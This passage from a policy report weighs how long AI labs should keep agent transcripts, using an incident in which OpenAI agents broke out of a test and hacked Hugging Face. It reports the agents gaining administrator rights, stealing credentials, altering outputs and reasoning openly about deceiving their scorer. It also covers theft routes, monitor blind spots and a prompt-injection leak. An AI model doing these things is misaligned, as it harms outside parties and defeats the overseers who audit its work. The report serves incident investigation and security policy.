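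OpenAI says, more reassuringly, that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it handed over. The monitors may read a different log, or the two teams may have counted different things as an attempt. Either way, a company should know which of its logs an agent can affect before it relies on them in an investigation.

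The agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about wanting to deceive the scorer, and they seemed uninterested in altering that reasoning. A laboratory that kept tool calls but discarded reasoning to save space or limit exposure would have lost the clearest evidence of the deception. Future agents may not be so frank, especially if the laboratory trains them on transcripts in which agents were caught through their reasoning.

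Investigators need to check a transcript against records that the agent cannot write. For example, a transcript might show a command that does nothing while the network log shows a large download from the same machine in the same minute. A reviewer with only the transcript would see nothing wrong. The comparison works only if both records are kept and have accurate timestamps.

In the Hugging Face case, much of this independent evidence came from outside OpenAI. Hugging Face had its platform logs. A security company had been watching two public repositories where the agents stored files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 files it catalogued. The upload times in its account, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, come from the company's own monitoring system, so they don't depend on anything the agents wrote. These times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

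The third source was a public link-shortening service, where the agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September, describes how a group of outsiders followed the chains of links and reassembled more than 80,000 pieces of attack code. The agents had tried to remove traces of their work, yet the links were still public more than two months later. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched what it had found. Some of the same links had also leaked its access keys, which it had already revoked.

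This outside evidence exists only because the agents left OpenAI's network. When an incident stays internal, such as an agent secretly sabotaging an experiment, the laboratory has only its own records to compare.

Those records may also be less independent than they seem. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. Stealing credentials may be a step toward changing logs, though it doesn't show that the agents changed any. The investigators' copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the service. Wijk and colleagues consider it unlikely that the agents materially changed the copy, but they can't rule it out. A laboratory can reduce this risk by sending logs straight to tamper-evident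 storage with separate credentials.

### What OpenAI kept private

The investigators could read the unredacted transcripts but could not publish everything in them. Their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of these to protect its intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some quantities, including details about transcript length, and some background on how it had trained and used the main model involved.

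OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish long passages of raw reasoning. They can show competitors how a model approaches a problem and hint at how the company trained it. But readers outside OpenAI need those passages to judge whether the investigators interpreted them fairly, particularly when an unreliable model chose many of them.

A critic could raise further objections to the access terms. OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. It also suggested changes to the report's emphasis and tone as well as its facts. The investigators could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They took no payment, but they accepted free model access, and METR needs good relations with AI companies to do this work again.

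METR admits much of this. Wijk and colleagues write that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and they state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to those conclusions except where they say so. They also describe OpenAI as forthcoming, and it did supply the larger set of transcripts after they complained about the first.

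The terms were a reasonable compromise for evidence of this kind. Three outsiders read the sensitive material on OpenAI's premises, so no copy of the full transcripts had to circulate. But everyone else has to trust the work those three people did in six days. A regulator or a second team can check that work later only if OpenAI keeps the transcripts. Deleting them would permanently leave the public with mostly thirty quotations and some paraphrases as a record of the agents' reasoning.

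### What investigators need besides transcripts

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (August 2025), published a year before the incident, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan say an investigator would need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Public incident reports usually leave out sensitive material such as the agent's reasoning, so the paper recommends that developers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

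The Hugging Face incident shows why logs alone are not enough to establish what agents did. The transcripts contained many plans to get past a check that the scorer would supposedly make. Only someone who knew how OpenAI had set up the test could tell the investigators that, as far as anyone knew, no such check existed. Without that information, an investigator might have spent days looking for the check's effects.

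OpenAI also reviewed results from many other attempts at ExploitGym and found 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, which is good evidence that agents turned to the board because they could not solve their tasks. This evidence came from combining the board's contents with ordinary test scores, which are small and easy to keep.

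The investigators had no access to the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody could put the model back in the same situation to see whether it would do the same thing. The investigators had to rely on the transcripts as evidence of how it had behaved.

In an earlier post, METR described what an independent inquiry into an AI system's behaviour should cover after an incident. METR later agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six resemble questions from that post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed. Three topics from the post were left for later: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

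The question about training depends most on old records. OpenAI investigated it internally by having models review the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one of the training runs behind the main model. Nobody outside the company has checked this finding, and checking it would require transcripts from well before the break-in.

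### How long the evidence had to last

The July 19 alert came 72 days after May 8. OpenAI also lists an earlier event, a file that agents wrote to the package service on April 20, and the detection lag is 90 days if counted from that date. The lag for the intrusion into Hugging Face was only six to eight days.

The 72-day lag is measured to the investigation of July 19, which is counted as the first. Responders had already looked into the agents' activity on June 27, a day after the agents gained administrator rights, so the lag for that event was arguably one day. But a short investigation that ends with "carry on" does not protect the evidence unless somebody also stops its deletion.

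The table below is hypothetical and does not describe OpenAI's practice. It assumes a company deletes every record at a fixed age and stops all deletion when the alert arrives on July 19.

| Event | Age on July 19 | With a 30-day limit | With a 90-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 20: agents first write a file to the package service | 90 days | Erased | Erased about four hours before the alert |
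| May 8: an agent attacks the service to get internet access | 72 days | Erased | Kept |
| May 12: an agent leaves the first note asking for help | 68 days | Erased | Kept |
| May 26: agents first reach the internet through the service | 54 days | Erased | Kept |
| June 17: agents first exchange messages on a second copy of the service | 32 days | Erased | Kept |
| June 26: agents gain administrator rights | 23 days | Kept | Kept |
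| July 11–13: agents break into Hugging Face | 6–8 days | Kept | Kept |

If logs had been kept for only 30 days, investigators could still have described the break-in but not how the behaviour began. They would also have lost the start of a relevant training run. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws its chronology from a talk OpenAI gave in August, puts the start of the "highly persistent" model's training on June 11, 38 days before the alert.

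How much evidence survives also depends on how quickly someone stops the deletion. If the 30-day limit had stayed in place during the investigation, the records of June 26 and 27 would have been gone by July 29, when METR and Redwood arrived. By August 15, when they returned to read the larger set of transcripts, everything from before July 16 would have been gone, including all records of the attack on Hugging Face. Whoever handles a first alert therefore needs the authority to pause deletion immediately, even if the alert looks minor and there is no legal duty to keep the records yet.

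Records can also be deleted during the clean-up. According to Willison, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages after the July 4 outage, but OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the compromised service's storage. Both can be true if the company saved a copy before clearing the live system, which is the right order.

Other cases from the same summer had similar or longer lags. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had reviewed its past security tests that month, going back to runs from April, and found that its models had breached three organisations. The April runs were at least 91 days old when Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. The review began earlier, so a 90-day limit on keeping logs might have preserved some of the April logs, but a 30-day limit would have erased them all.

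OpenAI learned in August that an Australian Medicare portal had been accessed in June. The exact dates are not known, but the lag was between 32 and 91 days, so a 30-day limit on keeping logs would have erased the record before OpenAI learned of the access. The founders of Parse, a start-up, found out on September 11 that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June, at least 73 days earlier, which led to the discovery of the links that Swarm traces describes. An outsider may be the first to notice an incident, and the developer can't control how long that takes.

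Neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a retention period for the logs involved. OpenAI describes agents' reasoning on May 8 and May 12, so it evidently still had some record of those runs when it began investigating in July. At least some records therefore survived for more than two months, but this does not show whether the company keeps all its transcripts that long or happened to have these.

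Faster detection would reduce the need for long retention. OpenAI now has models monitor agents' reasoning during training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. It says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour after seeing it. A monitor can miss a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of yet, and then the only way to find it is to search the old transcripts.

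## What a thief gains from stored records

The detail that let investigators reconstruct the July break-in also makes transcripts worth stealing. How much a thief would gain depends on both the files and the thief, since a hobbyist and a rival laboratory could do very different things with the same archive.

### RAND's framework

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their July 2026 report the first systematic roadmap for protecting algorithmic insights. These insights can improve an AI system before or during the main training run, in later tuning, or in how the company runs the finished model. An effective new learning-rate schedule would count. Weights, raw datasets, computing hardware and general knowledge that is already public do not count.

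The framework rests largely on expert judgement. RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten experts attended in person and ten contributed to remotely in their own time. The team also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past cases. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well defences would work. The team then compared the two ratings for gaps and adjusted its proposed security levels accordingly.

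RAND's catalogue lists 44 attack vectors (ways of obtaining an insight) in nine categories, from software exploits and bribery to an armed break-in. RAND took 38 of them from its earlier report on protecting model weights. Five of the six it added involve watching people or getting them to talk, because an insight can be short enough to say aloud.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes according to what they can spend on one operation:

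| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security experience, working for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, working for several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
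| 4 | 100 specialists with state support, working for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with state support, working for years | Up to $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders are in class 3, even though they have far less money than the others there, because they already have access. RAND's five security levels match these classes, so a laboratory at level 2 can probably stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target, but it isn't built to stop its own employees.

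These levels describe the protection a laboratory would probably need if it decided to keep a particular insight from a particular class of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend which insights to protect or estimate how much harm the theft of any one would cause.

The framework has some weaknesses as a guide to agent records. Only one of the 20 experts had a background in AI research, and the workshop took place 15 months before Anthropic counted 30,000 agents. None of the 44 vectors is specific to stored transcripts. The catalogue is more useful for working out how a thief might get in than for judging what an agent archive would be worth.

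### From one idea to an archive

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by six properties. The first four in the table below affect how hard the insight is to protect, and the last two affect how much a thief would want it. The comparison with an archive is this report's inference from their definitions.

| Property | One idea, such as a new schedule | An archive of agent records |
|---|---|---|
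| Size | A few sentences | Terabytes, though a search may find the few pages that matter |
| Access: who needs it for their work | The people who develop or use it | Engineers, monitoring staff, training teams and any agents that search past runs |
| Medium: where it is kept | People's memories, a slide, some lines of code | Text on servers and in backups, ready to copy |
| Observability: what outsiders can infer from the product | Sometimes a good deal | Very little about the attempts that failed |
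| Transferability: how well it works on other models and hardware | High if the idea is general | Mixed, because exact settings carry over less well than methods |
| Shelf life: how long it gives an advantage | Weeks to years | Different for each record |

Small ideas are the hardest to guard. Workshop participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Deleting logs would not prevent such leaks, but someone who overhears a call usually learns only one idea and still has to make it work.

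Suppose a rival hears that the company in the learning-rate example has had some success with a new schedule. The rival still has to choose a peak rate, a batch size and the point at which the rate starts to fall. If it steals the archive, it gets eleven settings files with their results. If it would otherwise have run the same eleven jobs, it can skip the nine that failed.

The archive would also save a thief from copying a mistake. The thief could find the unfair comparison behind the winning schedule by reading the transcript, as the engineer did, whereas someone with only the agent's report might waste a large training run on that schedule.

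A thief can also learn from the order in which the agent made its discoveries. The logs show which result led the agent to its next idea, and whether it dropped a line of work after a fair test or because it ran out of time. Work dropped for lack of time may be worth more to a rival than the finished method, which will become public if the company publishes it.

RAND's experts recognised the value of failures, and the coding scheme for their discussions lists knowing what does not work as one aspect of an insight. The cost of that knowledge is harder to estimate, but DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gives a rough idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding all earlier research and test experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware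 has other uses and serves more than one model, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of DeepSeek's failed experiments. Still, the final run was probably a small part of the cost of developing the recipe.

### Research, credentials and defences

A thief can take three different things from an archive, and the laboratory can recover from some of these losses more easily than others.

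Stolen research content is the loss that a laboratory cannot undo. Once a rival has read about a method, the laboratory can only hope to find a better one. The stolen content includes the agent's own discoveries and any code and internal documents it opened.

A thief could also find working credentials in the transcripts. An agent needs keys and tokens to reach the computing cluster and the data stores, and a command that prints its settings can leave one of them in the transcript. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 commits on GitHub, the code-hosting site, contain unprotected secrets. If agents exposed secrets at the same rate, about 550 of every 100,000 commits would contain them. A company that scans its commits for secrets should have a lower rate.

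If stolen logs contain an access key, the thief can use it to get into live systems until the company replaces it. A theft that yields no useful research can therefore still lead to a much worse one.

A thief can also learn about the laboratory's defences and plans from the archive. Transcripts contain the names of internal machines and show which requests the network refused. If the archive includes the verdicts of the monitor that reviews agents' activity, a thief can compare the transcripts it flagged with those it passed and work out what it misses. That would help somebody plan a second intrusion, or help an agent misbehave undetected. The researchers' instructions show what the laboratory wants to find out next, perhaps months before it announces anything.

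A laboratory can change its defences after a theft, but this takes longer than replacing a key, and the laboratory must first find out which records the thief read. Its plans are harder to change. Software that removes keys from transcripts is useful, but it doesn't protect the research or the plans.

### A thief who already has the code or the weights

Experiment logs are useful even to a thief who already has the company's code repository. The repository contains the working method and often the abandoned branches as well. But a large research codebase has many optional features, and the code alone may not show which of them the company uses in its best models or how much each one helps. The logs show both, and without them a thief would have to test the options one by one.

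Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can run or fine-tune a stolen model immediately, whereas a stolen insight helps to build many later models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained. For a thief who already has the weights, the archive shows how the laboratory made the model and what it was trying for the next one.

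A thief could also train a model on the transcripts. This is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count distillation from reasoning models among the innovations behind DeepSeek's success. Anyone with an account can collect a commercial model's answers, but developers often hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary. An internal archive contains that reasoning, along with the tool results and a record of whether each attempt worked. A thief could filter the runs and turn them into training examples the same way the laboratory would.

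A thief who also has the model's weights has much less need for stolen transcripts as training data, because the stolen model can write new ones. The thief would still want the archived results of past experiments, which the model can't supply without running the experiments again. How much a model would improve from training on stolen transcripts is as uncertain as how much the laboratory would gain from training on its own.

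### Routes to the records

The easiest way to reach the records is through a stolen employee account. RAND's experts thought that even attackers in class 1 could exploit exposed credentials, misconfigured systems or staff who fall for a trick, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The damage depends on what the account can access. If every researcher can search every transcript, which is convenient for debugging, one stolen password may give a thief the whole archive.

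A thief can learn details of a lab's technology by reaching a single internal system. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that an intruder had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Research agents were not yet in wide use, and the forum contained only what employees had chosen to tell one another. An intruder who got into an agent platform today would get the code and measurements as well as the discussion.

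An insider can steal records without breaking in. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026). The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. During that time he was also setting up an AI company in China. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* adds that he had an intern use his badge so he would appear to be at the office while he was in China pitching the company.

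A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. In September the judge sentenced him to 12 months less a day for the thefts. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and four others that it connects to the case.

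Much of what Ding took concerned hardware, which RAND's definition of an insight excludes, and none of the published descriptions mention agent transcripts. But his case is evidence of how an insider could steal such records. He had ordinary employee access, copied files for roughly a year, and was still at the company when he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023. An insider can memorise one good idea without leaving a trace, but he has to copy an archive to take it, which gives the company a chance to notice.

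If the laboratory sends its traces to an outside vendor, a thief can attack the vendor instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list cloud providers, collaboration tools, contractors and security tools with access to the code among the relevant vendors. The laboratory may not be able to see who reads the files on a vendor's servers, so it may learn of a theft only when the vendor reports it.

Backups and forgotten copies are a similar weak point because companies tend to watch them less closely than the main system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite breaches at Uber, Heathrow Airport and the US Department of Veterans Affairs that involved extra copies of sensitive data. Agents produce many experimental branches and abandoned repositories, and the same researchers warn that these may contain sensitive methods in an AI laboratory.

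Records can also leak through another AI system that has permission to read the archive. A laboratory might let its agents search past runs so that they don't repeat old mistakes. An agent that can read every team's transcripts may then include one team's unpublished method in an answer to someone on another team who has no right to see it. This can happen without an attack. RAND lists the same problem for coding assistants, which can have broader access to a company's code than any single employee.

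An outsider can also exploit such access with a prompt injection, which hides instructions to an AI system in text that the system will read. In 2025, researchers showed that a prompt injection could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and keys from private repositories, a vulnerability they called CamoLeak. A research agent that reads web pages and can search the archive faces the same kind of attack, and it would be using an account that the laboratory had approved.

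### Volume, obsolescence and computing power

One objection is that the archive is too large to steal or read. At the low estimate of 44 TB, a year of text would take about four days to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and a transfer that size should be easy to notice.

Reading the text would also be expensive. Wijk and colleagues' investigation spent roughly $300 on model access per transcript. At that price, a class 3 attacker's whole $1 million budget would pay for a little over 3,000 transcripts. But the investigators had to answer difficult questions about the agents' conduct, and a thief looking for training methods could probably spend much less per transcript.

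A sensible thief would take only the most useful records. The half-page reports are quick to read and identify the important runs, and the experiment logs show which of those runs succeeded. Ding's 2,000 pages would come to about 1.3 million tokens at 500 words a page. An agent producing a million tokens a day would write that much in about 32 hours. A valuable theft can therefore be tiny compared with the archive. The archive's size gives good protection against a thief who copies files at random, but very little against one who can use the laboratory's own search tools.

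Old records can still matter to a thief because some AI research innovations give an advantage for years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that others give one for only a few weeks, either because a better method replaces them or because someone else discovers the same thing.

A method that is out of date for its owner may still be useful to a rival that is further behind. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years behind the leader's needs eight times as much computing power to get the same result. Stealing the leader's year-old methods would reduce that to about 2.8 times as much. This is an upper limit on the gain, because no archive contains everything a laboratory knows, and the rate may have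 changed since 2023. Still, a laboratory can't judge how dangerous its old transcripts are by whether its own researchers still use them.

The better objection is that few thieves could do much with a stolen training method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that such a method is useful only to someone with enough chips, data and engineering talent to carry it out. Ding told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, a plan that would have taken enormous resources even with the documents. In a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", but NDTV Profit reports that he described it at sentencing as systematic and brazen.

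The need for chips and engineers rules out many thieves, but not the ones a leading laboratory has most reason to fear. A large competitor or a state-backed company already has both, and better methods would let it get more out of them. A thief with neither can sell the records to somebody who has them. Some methods also need little computing power. A small team can sometimes apply techniques for tuning a finished model, or for getting better answers from it, to a model whose weights are public.

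A hobbyist or a small criminal group may find the research the least useful part of the archive. They would gain more by searching it for working keys, which they can use the same day without training a model.

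## How long to keep records

A laboratory is legally fairly free to choose how long it keeps its agents' records. The main AI laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois set no clear retention period for ordinary research transcripts, although an incident or a lawsuit can override the laboratory's choice.

### The EU's six-month rule

The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule on agents' logs. Article 12 requires a high-risk AI system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider (the company that develops the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's intended use, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* notes, so some logs must be kept longer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) reports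 that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The rule applies to a research agent only if it is high-risk and falls within the Act's scope. Most research agents probably aren't high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and border control, and an agent that tests learning-rate schedules does none of these. But the list also covers some tools for managing workers, so an agent that graded human researchers' performance might count as high-risk.

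It is less clear whether the Act covers internal agents. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question but argues that the Act generally covers them. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an agent to its own staff in Paris arguably does this. If the agent runs in California and staff in Paris use its output, the Act may still apply.

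One objection is that Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this exclusion narrowly, because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he borrows from EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions and includes improving a production process in product research. On this reading, training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study it is scientific research, while improving GPU use or the learning-rate schedule is product-oriented.

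Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison with chemicals is loose. Work at CERN's particle accelerator is large-scale but clearly scientific. The term "scientific research" is also broader in EU privacy law, where it includes privately funded and applied work.

Research agents usually combine a general-purpose model, which the company may also sell, with software built only for research. The exclusion covers "AI systems or AI models", so the agent as a whole might qualify even if the model inside it does not. Pistillo leaves this point open. Article 2(8) separately excludes research on a system before anyone puts it into service. That covers work on the next model, but it doesn't obviously cover the agent doing the work, because staff are already using it.

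Even if Pistillo's broad reading is right, the six-month rule probably doesn't apply to an ordinary research agent, because such an agent isn't high-risk. The rule would also make a poor model for a voluntary policy. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on the views of 23 experts, point out that it doesn't specify which details of tool calls or memory changes a log must contain. They also warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises an attack built up in small steps.

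### Reports, audits and the records behind them

Other rules require developers to keep documents about their models for much longer than six months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but companies that sign it accept specific retention periods. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models.

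| Rule | What the developer must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Automatic logs | At least six months |
| EU code, serious incidents | Documentation of the relevant information gathered | At least five years |
| EU code, model documentation | Descriptions of the model's architecture, safety tests and safeguards | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |
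| California's SB 53 | The full version of anything it redacts from a required publication | Five years |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The full version of anything it redacts from its transparency report | Five years |
| Illinois's SB 315, phased in from January 2027 | The full version of anything it redacts from a required publication | Five years |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | The full audit report | As long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years |

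Most of these duties cover finished documents, which are few and easy to guard. The EU code's incident rule comes closest to covering transcripts. After a serious incident, a signatory must analyse the root cause and describe the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. For an incident involving an agent, that information is mostly in the transcripts. A company that deleted them could not show that its analysis was right, though it might argue that keeping the written analysis for five years is enough.

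The code doesn't require signatories to keep ordinary transcripts in case one later matters. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It must give the required information to the best of its knowledge, but it may know very little if it has already deleted the transcripts.

California's law creates a similar difficulty. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), as copied in AGORA's database of AI legislation, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A few falsified tool calls may not meet that standard, but a company can hardly tell without the transcript.

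Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. New York has the same requirement unless the regulator agrees to another schedule, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. A company that deletes transcripts after 30 days has to assess most of each quarter from summaries and memory. Neither law forbids deleting them that early, but the reporting schedule is a good practical reason to keep transcripts for at least three months.

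New York's deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, shorter than California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The version of the act the governor first signed would also have required developers to record and keep information on their testing, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's account of the amended act does not list that requirement.

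Illinois comes closest to requiring someone to examine the underlying records. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions limit the number of copies, but access doesn't help an auditor review how the company handled an alert ten months ago if the company has since deleted the transcript.

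Privacy law can also require deletion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and a transcript may contain employees' names or passages from a dataset about real people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed the conflict between tracing an agent's errors and collecting less data. The paper suggests retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator may need. For research transcripts, this means copying the relevant runs out of the routine archive when an incident begins, so the company can keep deleting the rest.

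### When a court stops deletion

In the United States, a company must keep relevant records, under what is called a legal hold, once it can reasonably expect to be sued, which may be well before anyone files a case. Routinely deleting records before that point is generally lawful. A federal court can penalise a company that loses electronic records it should have kept. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost records were unfavourable, require a finding that the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

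A preservation order can override a company's deletion schedule, as one did in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI. The newspaper and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence that it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. On May 13, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve, and store separately, all output logs that it would normally delete, until the court said otherwise. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises, but the district judge upheld the order in June.

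The general duty to save new logs ended on September 26, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved for the case. It said it stored the data in a separate system that only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open.

Those were users' conversations, but a court could issue the same kind of order for research transcripts. For example, a rival might sue a laboratory, alleging that its agents had used the rival's stolen code. The laboratory would then need to keep the transcripts for the agents and dates in dispute while still deleting the rest on schedule. If its software can only switch deletion on or off for the whole archive, it might have to keep every transcript indefinitely, even if its normal limit is 30 days.

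Litigants will want these records, according to the law firm Steptoe, because an agent may write down the information it had and its reasons for going ahead, whereas lawyers usually have to infer what a company knew from emails and calendars. The federal rule on handing over documents covers data stored in any medium, including an agent's notes. Such a record could matter in a patent case, where deliberate infringement can increase the damages, or in a trade-secret case, which can depend on whether the company had reason to know that someone obtained the secret improperly.

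A lawsuit can give a competitor's lawyers and experts access to transcripts. Courts can limit how the transcripts are used. For example, Steptoe describes "prosecution bars", which keep lawyers who have seen a rival's confidential information from drafting related patents. Still, each law firm that receives a copy is another place the transcripts could be stolen from.

Another, less respectable reason for a company to prefer a short limit is that the transcripts could embarrass it in a lawsuit. Investigators often need those same transcripts, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the company chose a 30-day limit to protect them from theft or to keep them out of court. A limit is easier to defend if the company adopted it before any dispute and applies it to every team than if it introduced the limit after an incident.

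### Reasonable measures for trade secrets

Trade-secret law gives laboratories a reason to guard their archives even if nobody ever breaks in. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only while its owner takes "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", so a careless laboratory may lose the right to sue a thief.

The law firm Shumaker's *Chatty Chatbots* warns that a company's logs can become evidence of its carelessness. Engineers may turn on detailed logging to fix a problem, then send the logs to an outside service that helps search them. If those logs contain confidential material and lack proper access controls, a person accused of stealing that material can argue that the company was not really keeping it secret. Shumaker recommends separating agents' stored memories by sensitivity, with different access rules and retention policies for each group.

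A laboratory could keep its transcripts for ten years and still pass the test if it restricted access, recorded who read what and bound its staff and vendors to secrecy. Deleting everything after a week might not be enough if every contractor could search the logs until then. A retention limit helps mainly by showing that the laboratory thought about which secrets it needed to store.

Old records can also support the laboratory's claims. If a competitor accuses it of stealing a method, dated transcripts may show that its agents found the method independently. For patents, Shumaker advises companies to keep clear records of what people contributed to inventions made with an AI system's help. The laboratory would need its researchers' instructions to the agent and their decisions about the agent's suggestions, but probably not the text of every file the agent opened.

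### Thirty months for security logs

Security teams settled on much longer periods before AI research agents existed. In August 2021, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies in memorandum M-21-31 to keep most security logs for 12 months in storage that they can search immediately, and then for another 18 months in slower storage. Russian hackers had recently spied on several agencies through compromised updates of SolarWinds software, and the hack was discovered about nine months after the first of these updates.

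The card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is less demanding. Companies that handle payment cards must keep their audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

The federal memorandum doesn't bind AI developers when they store their own research, and it mainly covers logs that are not much like an agent's transcript. A typical security log records that an account signed in or that a machine connected to an address. Such logs help a thief map the network but contain little research, whereas a transcript contains the research itself.

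The memorandum sets a shorter retention period for the content of traffic than for records of events. Full packet capture, which copies what passes over a network, must be kept for only 72 hours. An obvious reason is the volume of data, and copies of traffic can also expose secrets. The 30-month standard applies to records of events, so it does not justify keeping all of a laboratory's transcripts. It does support keeping the log of who opened a transcript for 30 months, even if the transcript itself is deleted much sooner.

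### A rule for when to delete

If no law requires a laboratory to keep a record, the laboratory can check each day whether the expected benefit of having it exceeds the expected loss from theft. It should keep the record as long as the benefit is larger.

Take all the transcripts that a company's agents produce in one day as a single record. The figures in the table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
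|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Benefit per day of keeping the record when it is new | $10,000 |
| β | Rate at which the benefit shrinks | 0.0231 per day, so it halves every 30 days |
| λ | Chance on any day that a thief takes the record | 1 in 10,000, or about 3.6% a year |
| ℓ₀ | Loss to the company if a thief takes the record when it is new | $10 million |
| δ | Rate at which that loss shrinks | 0.0029 per day, so it halves every 240 days |
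| c | Cost per day of holding the record | Close to zero |
| T | Age at which the company should delete the record | To be calculated |

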